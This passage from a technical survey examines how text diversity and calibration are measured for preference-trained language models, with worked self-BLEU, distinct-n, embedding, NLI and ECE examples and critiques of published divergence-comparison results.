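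Researchers can instead report every model on every divergence, as Go and colleagues did. The resulting table shows whether each model does better on the divergence it was trained to minimize. If a model loses on its own divergence, its training needs to be checked. If all the models were exact optima with equal reward, none could beat the others on every divergence. When one model does, as happened in some of the f-DPG tasks, the others probably trained badly. Ease of training may be a good reason to use the winning method, but the result isn't evidence that its optimum is better.

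The table has practical limits too. Reverse KL from a target is infinite if the policy can produce anything that the target forbids, so Go and colleagues could not train with it or measure it on the strict version of the word-inclusion tasks. A developer also can't tell which model to use from a table with a different winner in each row.

Measures that no objective trained on are closer to what users notice. Gui and colleagues compared average response length at similar win rates, using single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's preference data. Models differed widely in length, and their estimated KL did not reflect these differences. Best-of-8 sampling, and a model trained to imitate it, had high win rates with little change in length, while other methods changed length more to reach similar win rates. Kruszewski and colleagues tested their models on theorem proving in the formal language Lean,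 where software can check each proof. They plotted precision (roughly, how reliably a model produces correct proofs) against coverage (roughly, how many different theorems it can prove), and reported that their models had the best coverage of any method they compared.

An independent measure can still favour one method if the reference model happens to score well on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a reverse KL penalty with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions it found earlier. The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and six values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3. The table gives the results for the largest value. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, and a higher diversity score means more varied solutions.

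| Task | Diversity, KL penalty | Diversity, replay | Pass@8, KL penalty | Pass@8, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.557 | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.207 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the KL penalty did better than replay on both measures, but the model's diversity was already 0.91 before training, so staying close to the reference model was enough to keep it high. On MathIR, the penalty preserved slightly more diversity but lost most of the correct answers. On a third task, graph problems, replay had the better trade-off at every $\beta$ the researchers tried. Although neither measure was part of the KL penalty, the ranking still depended on the task, particularly on how varied the reference model's solutions were before training.

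## Measuring variety of wording

Studies of divergence penalties usually measure diversity with predictive entropy, distinct-n and self-BLEU. Entropy comes from the model's probabilities, while the other two count shared words in sampled text. Wang and colleagues used all three to compare six divergences on dialogue. Factors other than variety, such as response length, also affect each measure.

### Entropy and distinct-n

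Predictive entropy, the spread of a policy's probability over outputs, has the formula

$$H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

Entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39, for a model that gives four responses with equal probability, and zero for one that always gives the same response. For real text, researchers estimate it by sampling responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities. The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of the entropies of its next-token distributions, so it tends to grow with length. Go and colleagues reported entropy per token, which largely removes this effect.

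Distinct-n needs only the text. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the samples divided by the total number. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question about transport:

- A: the bus leaves from the station
- B: the bus departs from the station
- C: a taxi waits near the hotel

The examples contain 18 words, 11 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.61. Of the 15 pairs of adjacent words, 12 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.80. A and B mean the same thing, but both measures count the difference between "leaves" and "departs" as variety.

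### Self-BLEU on three sentences

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a software platform for testing text generators, introduced self-BLEU. It adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how much of a candidate sentence also appears in a set of reference sentences. Self-BLEU takes each sample in turn as the candidate, uses all the others as references, and averages the scores. With n-grams of up to two words, the calculation for sentence A is:

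1. Count the words of A that also appear in B or C. A repeated word counts only as often as it appears in a single reference. Every word except "leaves" matches, which gives 5/6.
2. Do the same for word pairs. "The bus", "from the" and "the station" match, which gives 3/5.
3. Take the geometric mean, $\sqrt{5/6\times 3/5}=0.71$.
4. If the candidate has $c$ words and the reference closest to it in length has $r$, multiply by $e^{1-r/c}$ when $c$ is smaller than $r$. All three sentences have six words, so nothing changes.

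| Candidate | Words matched | Pairs matched | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 |
| B | 5/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 |
| C | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The average is 0.47, and a lower value means more varied wording. C scores zero because it shares no word pair with the others, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Many programs replace such zeros with a small number, so scores for short texts can depend on the software used.

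Papers also define self-BLEU in two ways. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) follows Zhu and colleagues in comparing each text with all the others together, while *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes an average over pairs of texts. For the same three sentences, the pairwise average is 0.24, half the value from the first method, because A and B score 0.71 against each other and every pair with C scores zero. The name doesn't always show which version a paper uses. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) calls its measure average pairwise BLEU but compares each output with all the others together.

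Self-BLEU and distinct-n can indicate opposite changes in variety when a model repeats itself. If the model writes sentence A twice in a row, the number of matches stays the same but the number of words doubles, so A's score drops to 0.34 and self-BLEU falls from 0.47 to 0.35. The lower self-BLEU indicates more variety, but distinct-2 also falls, from 0.80 to 0.62, which indicates less. Repetition was a problem in the f-DPO study, where the Jensen–Shannon model kept repeating a sentence about ribosomes.

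### How length changes the scores

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that the more words a text already contains, the less likely the next one is to be new. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found that, on several conversation datasets, the score fell roughly in a straight line as the samples got longer.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows how large the effect can be. It compares 500 news articles with six language models' summaries of them. The n-gram diversity score in the table is the sum of distinct-1 through distinct-4, so its maximum is 4.

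| Text | Average length | N-gram diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.64 | 0.003 |
| First three sentences of each article | 76 | 3.04 | 0 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| Mistral summaries | 115 | 2.93 | 0.036 |
| Llama-2 summaries | 107 | 2.87 | 0.001 |
| StableBeluga summaries | 91 | 3.03 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 3.12 | 0.001 |

Journalists wrote both the full articles and their opening sentences, but the openings look much more varied because they are shorter. The full articles even score slightly lower for variety than StableLM's summaries.

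A common correction, the expectation-adjusted distinct score, divides the number of different tokens $N$ by the number that random sampling would produce:

$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, drawing 1,000 tokens at random gives about 990 different ones, while drawing 100,000 gives about 43,200. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the adjusted score as independent of length. That is too generous, since the formula assumes that all words are equally common.

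The correction has almost no effect for longer n-grams. *Beyond Surface Alignment* replaces $V$ with the number of possible n-grams, which in this example would be 2.5 billion for pairs of tokens. Among 100,000 random draws from that many pairs, only about two would be repeats. The denominator is therefore practically equal to $C$, so the adjusted score is practically the same as distinct-2 and depends just as much on length.

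Self-BLEU may still depend on text length, although *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found only a low correlation between them. Each summary in that study was about a different article, so the texts overlapped very little and every score lay between 0 and 0.047. Cutting all the texts to the same length also changed which models had the highest self-BLEU, from StableBeluga and Mistral to Llama-2 and StableLM. Several responses to the same prompt overlap far more than these summaries, and longer responses give each candidate more n-grams to match. The paper recommends always reporting text length alongside diversity scores.

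### Number of samples and n-gram order

Adding samples usually raises self-BLEU even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model in the transport example produces a fourth answer, "a taxi leaves from the hotel". It shares wording with all the other answers, though it doesn't closely resemble any of them, and scores 0.89. A's score rises to 0.89 and C's from zero to 0.52, because the new answer gives both more phrases to match. Self-BLEU rises from 0.47 to 0.75, while distinct-2 falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

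When the measure uses all the other samples as references, an extra sample can add matches but not remove them, so only the length adjustment can lower the score. The pairwise version avoids this problem because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of samples. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that Zhu and colleagues never made clear how many sentences they generated. It compares each of 1,000 sentences with the other 999. *Beyond Surface Alignment* uses 10 outputs per prompt and Wang and colleagues used 25, so their scores are not directly comparable.

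The length of the longest n-gram in the calculation matters at least as much. The three transport sentences have a self-BLEU of 0.61 when the longest n-gram is one word, 0.47 when it is two, 0.33 when it is three, and zero when it is four. Zhu and colleagues trained a set of text generators on image captions and reported self-BLEU for each at four maximum n-gram lengths. In the table, MLE is an ordinary language model trained to predict the next word, and the other three add a second network that learns to distinguish generated text from real text.

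| Longest n-gram | MLE | SeqGAN | TextGAN | LeakGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.966 |
| 3 | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.931 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.804 | 0.848 |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.489 | 0.746 | 0.780 |

By self-BLEU, TextGAN looks more varied than SeqGAN at order 2 (word pairs) but much less varied at every higher order. TextGAN is the least varied of all the models at order 3, and LeakGAN is the least varied at the other orders. A self-BLEU of 0.88 could therefore mean moderate or severe repetition depending on the order, which many papers don't report.

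### Sampling temperature

Researchers also choose how to sample. Temperature $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 97.5% and 2.5%, and a temperature of 1.4 changes them to 83% and 17%. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 then keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, and discards the rest. In this example, the model never produces the second token at a temperature of 0.6.

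Nucleus sampling can hide differences between divergences, because it may discard some of the improbable outputs that a forward KL penalty preserves. Entropy calculated from the full distribution includes the probability of these outputs, whereas distinct-n and self-BLEU measure only the sampled text.

### The f-DPO dialogue experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH preference data with six divergences. They generated 25 responses for each test prompt, using nucleus sampling at 0.95. These are the results at a temperature of 1.0, with alpha ranging from 0 (reverse KL) to 1 (forward KL).

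| Training divergence | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Entropy | Distinct-2 | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 0.880 | 12.25 | 0.151 | 0.021 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 0.878 | 12.31 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Alpha = 0.3 | 59.77% | 0.849 | 12.85 | 0.199 | 0.026 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 61.72% | 0.841 | 12.90 | 0.206 | 0.028 |
| Alpha = 0.7 | 57.42% | 0.839 | 12.98 | 0.202 | 0.027 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 0.834 | 13.01 | 0.210 | 0.029 |

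Entropy rises and self-BLEU falls steadily from the top row to the bottom, while accuracy mostly falls. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can trade alignment against diversity by choosing a different divergence.

The forward KL row is the weakest support for that conclusion. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. If the test had 256 pairs, as the percentages suggest, forward KL got 139 right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The model may have learned little about the preferences, in which case its varied wording could be what it had before preference training. Wang and colleagues don't report the supervised model's scores, so the table can't show whether forward KL preserved variety through successful training or just changed the model less. Sun and colleagues did include their supervised models in the curiosity study, and preference training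 had clearly reduced variety there.

All six rows probably used the same $\beta$, although Wang and colleagues don't give its value for this experiment. They followed the training configuration of the original DPO study, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which gives a default of 0.1. A copy of that study's code also uses 0.1 in its example of training Pythia 2.8B on HH. If the f-DPO runs kept that value, forward KL had a much stronger penalty than reverse KL.

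A stronger penalty doesn't explain the low accuracy by itself. Wang and colleagues don't say how they calculated accuracy, but the usual test compares the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the two responses. For any of these divergences, $f'$ increases with that ratio, so comparing $\beta f'$ instead would rank every pair the same way. At the exact optimum, the ratio also increases with the reward. A larger $\beta$ brings the ratios closer to 1 but doesn't change their order.

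If every run had reached its exact optimum, all six models would therefore have had the same accuracy. The drop from 67% to 54% must then come from how well each loss trained the model or how well the model generalized to new pairs, not from a trade-off built into the penalties. One useful check would be to measure how varied the responses were at an early checkpoint of the reverse KL run, when its accuracy was also about 54%.

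Wang and colleagues give no error bars and don't mention repeated runs with different random seeds. With 256 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the order of the three alpha values is unreliable. They also don't report response lengths, even though Gui and colleagues found large differences in length between preference-trained models with similar win rates. If two models used the same number of distinct word pairs, but one wrote 39% more text, their distinct-2 scores would differ by as much as those of reverse and forward KL.

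The diversity columns are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues don't give the n-gram order for self-BLEU or a formula for entropy. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its average entropy per token can't exceed about 10.8 in natural-log units, but every entropy value in the table is higher. The values may be for whole responses, and so depend on length, or they may be in different units.

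The distinct-1 scores are surprisingly low. With a score of 0.021, 25 responses of 100 words each would contain only about 50 different words, so Wang and colleagues probably pooled responses to many prompts before counting. If so, the distinct scores reflect both how much the model's answers to one prompt differ and how much its wording changes from prompt to prompt.

### The same models at three temperatures

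The appendix to the f-DPO paper repeats the measurements at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4.

| Training divergence | Self-BLEU, 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Distinct-2, 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.798 | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.800 | 0.066 | 0.159 | 0.644 |
| Alpha = 0.3 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.090 | 0.199 | 0.695 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 0.858 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.095 | 0.206 | 0.669 |
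| Alpha = 0.7 | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.202 | 0.666 |
| Forward KL | 0.852 | 0.834 | 0.757 | 0.093 | 0.210 | 0.708 |

Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as similar at all three temperatures. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon do remain separate from the other four, but the order within those groups changes. Jensen–Shannon has a lower self-BLEU than reverse KL at temperature 1.0 and a higher one at 0.6 and 1.4. The gap is only 0.001 to 0.002 each time, too small to call either model more varied on this measure. Distinct-2 is higher for Jensen–Shannon at the two lower temperatures and for reverse KL at 1.4.

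The size of the main effect also changes with temperature. Forward KL's self-BLEU is 0.015 below reverse KL's at a temperature of 0.6 and 0.046 below it at 1.0, so sampling only at 0.6 would have shown about a third of the difference seen at 1.0.

Between 0.6 and 1.0, reverse KL's distinct-2 more than doubles, as expected from more random sampling. Strangely, its self-BLEU also rises, from 0.867 to 0.880. Jensen–Shannon shows the same rise, but the other four models don't. The published results don't include the responses or their lengths, so the cause can't be determined from them. Either self-BLEU can go up when sampling becomes more random, or something unreported moved it by at least 0.013. In both cases, differences that small warrant caution. The gap of 0.046 between reverse and forward KL at 1.0 is more credible because it is about three and a half times as large, but it also has no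 error bar.

Temperature also has a larger effect than the choice of divergence. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 lowers the reverse KL model's self-BLEU by 0.082, almost twice as much as switching to forward KL at 1.0. Sampling temperature can't affect the accuracy test, because the test uses responses already in the dataset. On these measures, the reverse KL model at 1.4 therefore scores better than the forward KL model at 1.0 for both accuracy and variety, with no change to its training.

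That comparison would be unfair, since accuracy doesn't measure whether the text is still readable at a temperature of 1.4. The study judged generated text only on MT-Bench, at a temperature of 0.7. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. It also found that preference training was associated with less varied wording in computer programs, particularly after reinforcement learning, and with more varied wording in creative writing.

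## Measuring variety of meaning

Two responses can share almost no words and make the same point, or differ by one word and disagree. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, call variety of wording "form" and variety of meaning "content". In one example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ only in form, while "Nothing, really" and "You won't believe what happened!" differ in content.

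Self-BLEU and distinct-n measure form, so they can rank two sets of answers the wrong way round for a reader who cares about content. Suppose two models each answer the question of when a bus leaves three times:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | the bus leaves at noon | the bus leaves at noon |
| Second answer | departure is at twelve | the bus leaves at nine |
| Third answer | it sets off at midday | the bus leaves at three |
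| Self-BLEU, up to word pairs | 0 | 0.77 |
| Different departure times | 1 | 3 |

Model 1's answers have no word pair in common, so each scores zero. In each of Model 2's answers, four of the five words and three of the four word pairs also appear in the others, so each scores $\sqrt{4/5\times 3/4}=0.77$. Model 1 is therefore more varied by self-BLEU, although its answers all give the same departure time.

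### Embeddings, contradictions and counts

The most common semantic metric uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For $K$ samples with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, embedding diversity is the average distance over all pairs:

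$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big).$$

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example in which self-BLEU and an embedding metric disagree. Two sets of four sentences use the words "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and the second set mostly rearranges the phrases of one sentence. Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied text, is 0.51 for the first set and 0.41 for the second, so the rearranged sentences look more varied. The Vendi Score, which converts the similarities between embeddings into an effective number of different sentences, is 2.7 for the first set and 1.9 for the second.

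Embeddings would probably work less well on the bus times, since Model 2's answers share a topic and structure and differ only in a detail. A natural-language-inference (NLI) model suits this case better. It classifies a pair of sentences as an entailment if the second follows from the first, a contradiction if they can't both be true, and neutral otherwise. A simple NLI diversity score is the average over pairs, counting each contradiction as $+1$, each neutral pair as 0 and each entailment as $-1$. If the classifier makes no mistakes, Model 1 scores $-1$ and Model 2 scores $+1$.

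But a bus has one departure time, so at least two of Model 2's answers are wrong. On factual questions, NLI diversity scores a model higher for being inconsistent. It can also miss variety on creative tasks, because two stories about different people usually neither contradict nor entail each other.

The third approach sorts the outputs into groups with the same meaning and counts the groups. The count is easy to interpret, but it requires a rule for when two outputs mean the same thing. Software can apply such a rule to programs by running them, but prose usually requires a person or another language model to apply it.

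### Tests against human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested the metrics in two ways. First, they generated sets of responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and calculated the rank correlation between each metric and the temperature. Second, they asked people to write five responses with different content, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. A good measure of variety in content should score the five different responses higher than the five rephrasings. The table gives the correlations for distinct-n, the embedding model Sentence-BERT, and human ratings of each set's diversity.

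| Task | Temperature: distinct-n | Sentence-BERT | People | Content: distinct-n | Sentence-BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a story | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replying to a comment | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Continuing three words | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Sentence-BERT did much better than distinct-n on content, and people did better than both. Tevet and Berant infer from the temperature results that temperature mostly changes form. This inference is less well supported than the content result, because human ratings also rose clearly with temperature, and their lower correlation may partly reflect disagreement between raters.

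Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern with an entropy bonus, which also makes a policy more random. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, they trained a small model to write test prompts that expose unwanted behaviour in other models. The entropy bonus slightly raised embedding diversity but left diversity by self-BLEU unchanged, while a bonus for low self-BLEU raised both. If they had measured only self-BLEU, the entropy bonus would have appeared to have no effect on variety.

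Zhang and colleagues compared twelve metrics with diversity ratings from GPT-4o. They used ordinary sentences, paraphrases, and deliberately bad text, such as sentences with their words in random order. The table shows how often four of the metrics agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, compared with 50% for guessing. These sentences were based on GPT-4-turbo's output.

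| Metric | Good sentences | Bad sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Average embedding distance | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi Score with embeddings | 80.2% | 81.1% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend embedding metrics, but self-BLEU did as well as average embedding distance on good sentences. Most of its disadvantage comes from bad sentences, where GPT-4o's judgments, the standard of comparison, are also less secure. GPT-4o was instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, and the human check covered only pairs of good sets. In that check, five annotators agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average.

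Embedding metrics also do not filter out nonsense. Average embedding distance was 0.27 for ordinary sentences and 0.42 for grammatical but absurd ones. People have the opposite bias. Tevet and Berant told raters to ignore quality because raters in pilot tests had given low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets.

### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

A model that always writes the same summary of a given post has no variety for that prompt, but it still has variety across prompts if its summaries of different posts differ. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured these two kinds of variety separately. For per-prompt diversity, they sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1, scored each set of 16, and averaged the scores. For across-prompt diversity, they took one output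 for each prompt and scored the 500 outputs as a single set.

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. PPO started from the supervised model and used a reverse KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Their main models, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, summarized Reddit posts and followed instructions. They measured diversity with an NLI score, embedding diversity from Sentence-BERT, and the expectation-adjusted distinct score averaged over n-grams of one to five words.

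On summaries, the LLaMA model trained with PPO scored much lower than the supervised model on the distinct and embedding measures of per-prompt diversity, but there was no meaningful difference on the NLI measure. Across prompts, the PPO model's outputs were only slightly less varied. Initial tests on instruction following found no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because the metrics suit short texts and are sensitive to length.

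They repeated the summarization experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models. These are the results for the smallest and the largest:

| Model and metric | Per prompt: supervised | PPO | Across prompts: supervised | PPO | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, distinct | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 125M, embedding | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 125M, NLI | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
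| 6.7B, distinct | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6.7B, embedding | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 6.7B, NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The largest PPO model had an embedding score of 0.06, which means it wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts were exactly as varied as the supervised model's on all three metrics, so sampling only one response per prompt would not have revealed this loss of variety.

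Kirk and colleagues interpret the drop across prompts as a second form of collapse, in which a model tends to produce certain content whatever the prompt. The OPT results support this for the smallest model but not for the largest. The NLI results are also inconsistent, with a large per-prompt drop in the OPT models and none in LLaMA. Some OPT scores are below −1, so they can't be simple averages of +1, 0 and −1 and must use a different scale.

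A divergence penalty compares the policy with the reference model separately for each prompt, so measuring diversity per prompt tests the penalty's effect more directly.

### Raising the KL coefficient

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA summarization models with reverse KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Raising the coefficient made the outputs less varied and generally lowered the win rate against reference summaries. This drop in variety is the opposite of what we would expect if PPO reduces variety by moving the policy away from the supervised model, because a stronger penalty should then restore some of it.

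This is hard to reconcile with the objective. The supervised model has a KL of zero, so at the optimum $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ can't exceed the gain in reward over that model. The plot of mean reward in the main run covers values from −1 to 1, a gain of about 2. If the gain is no larger at $\beta=1$, the optimal policy has a KL of at most 2 for a whole summary. A KL of 2 is enough to produce only the best summaries, those that make up the top seventh of the supervised model's probability. If the policy always wrote the same 30-token summary, and each token had a probability of one third under the supervised model, the KL would be $30\log 3$, or about 33.

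The models with strong penalties were therefore probably far from their optima. One possible cause is noise in the KL term that PPO added to the reward of each output. Raising the coefficient from 0.05 to 1.0 multiplies any sampling noise in that term by 20, which could make training less reliable. Kirk and colleagues don't give an explanation. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a larger coefficient will restore variety in practice, but it is weak evidence about which policy is optimal under a reverse KL penalty.

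Hong and colleagues found the more intuitive pattern, in which a larger reverse KL coefficient gave more variety but fewer of the test prompts worked. They too used PPO, but their reference model was the original GPT-2 instead of a fine-tuned model. They also evaluated test prompts from throughout training, including the early stages when the policy was still close to GPT-2, whereas Kirk and colleagues evaluated finished models. The two sweeps differ in too many ways to show which result is typical.

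### Counting only usable outputs

Shypula and colleagues proposed "effective semantic diversity", which gives credit only for outputs that are good enough and different in meaning. They compared base, supervised and preference-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks, which specify a program's input but not what it should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results on all inputs, however different their code. In its simplest form, the score is the number of different meanings among the valid programs, divided by 32.

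GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story written for 100 creative-writing prompts and the similarity of pairs of stories. The next table compares preference-tuned models with supervised ones by Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. Positive values mean the preference-tuned models scored higher.

| Measure | Programs | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | 0.97 | 2.36 |
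| Semantic diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Semantic diversity among valid programs | −1.31 | not reported |

The second row measures variety using embeddings for programs and the judge's similarity ratings for stories. On this measure, preference tuning reduced variety, as in most earlier work. When the measure also accounts for quality, preference tuning increased the score in both domains. The last row shows that this happened because the preference-tuned models wrote so many more valid programs that their overall score rose, even though they repeated themselves more often among those programs.

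For the statistical comparisons, Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version of the score for programs. As printed, it counts a pair as different if one program is valid and the other isn't, so invalid programs can raise the score. Suppose 16 of a model's 32 programs are valid and identical, and the other 16 are invalid because they crash. The rule counts 256 of the 496 pairs as different, for a score of 0.52. If all 32 programs were valid and identical, the score would be 0. The simple count gives 1/32 in both cases. If the experiments used the printed rule, some of the measured diversity in programs came from mixing valid and invalid code.

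### Whether quality counts twice

The simple score is the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{\text{different valid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}=\frac{\text{valid outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}\times\frac{\text{different valid outputs}}{\text{valid outputs}}.$$

Suppose a supervised model writes 32 programs, of which 12 are valid, and 9 of the valid ones are distinct. A preference-tuned model also writes 32, of which 26 are valid, and 13 of those are distinct. The share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 75% to 50%, but the score, which divides the number of distinct valid programs by all 32, rises from 0.28 to 0.41.

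Quality has even more weight in the formula for stories, which multiplies the distance between two stories by the quality of each. Raising every story's quality from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the score by 2.25, so the score would still rise if the average distance between stories fell by half. The quality ratings also come from a language model, whose criteria for a good story are probably close to what preference tuning optimizes.

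The combined score is the right measure for someone who needs many different usable answers, because it covers both quality and diversity in a single number. It becomes a problem when a researcher plots it against reward or win rate to study the trade-off between alignment and diversity. Higher quality raises both measures, so a method that only makes more of its outputs valid appears to improve both alignment and diversity.

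This problem especially affects comparisons of divergences. Under a pass/fail reward, as shown earlier, the optimal policies for different divergences all keep the correct answers to a prompt in their original proportions. For example, if a prompt has four equally likely correct answers and the reference model succeeds half the time, the success rates at $\beta=1$ are 85% under f-DPO's Jensen–Shannon, 73% under reverse KL and 71% under forward KL. The expected numbers of different correct answers in four samples are 2.46, 2.22 and 2.16, respectively. Jensen–Shannon appears most diverse only because its penalty is weaker at that $\beta$.

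Reporting the share of valid outputs separately from the variety among them is safer. The measure of variety should be the chance that two randomly chosen valid outputs differ. The ratio of distinct outputs to valid ones tends to be higher for a model with few valid outputs, because it has had fewer chances to repeat itself. Shypula and colleagues adopted pairwise scores partly for this reason.

### Metrics used to compare divergences

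The main comparisons of divergences measured diversity in wording and probability. Wang and colleagues used entropy, self-BLEU and distinct-n for f-DPO, and Go and colleagues used entropy and self-BLEU for f-DPG. Neither study reported embedding diversity, NLI diversity or a count of different valid outputs. Kirk and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both measured diversity of meaning, but they varied only the strength of a reverse KL penalty. Shypula and colleagues compared training methods.

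GX-Chen and colleagues came closest in their MARA experiment. The forward KL version produced more distinct answers than the reverse KL version, but the difference was only about 1.4 standard errors, and both versions also changed the rewards. Kruszewski and colleagues measured coverage of theorems, which is closer to pass@k than to variety among answers to one prompt.

Forward KL had lower self-BLEU in the f-DPO study, but it is still unknown whether this reflects more ideas or just more paraphrases. The study's 25 responses to each prompt form 300 pairs, which could be scored with embeddings and NLI without further training.

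## Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\big|\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)-p\big|\Big].$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group makes up half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

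A model can have an ECE of zero and be useless. As Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a forecaster who always predicts the average outcome is perfectly calibrated. On a test with four options, a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every option 25%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model trained only to reduce ECE moved toward random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

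### Estimating ECE with bins

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) needs many answers at each confidence level, but a language model's probabilities almost never repeat exactly. If each confidence occurs only once, each group contains one answer, and its accuracy is either 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model with confidences close to 70% would then appear to have an ECE of about 0.42.

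Researchers therefore sort answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{binned}}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $m$.

Binning can understate calibration error, because opposite errors cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 62% confidence, of which 72 are right, and 100 at 68% confidence, of which 58 are right. Each group is off by 0.10. But if both fall in a bin from 60% to 70%, the average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the binned ECE is zero.

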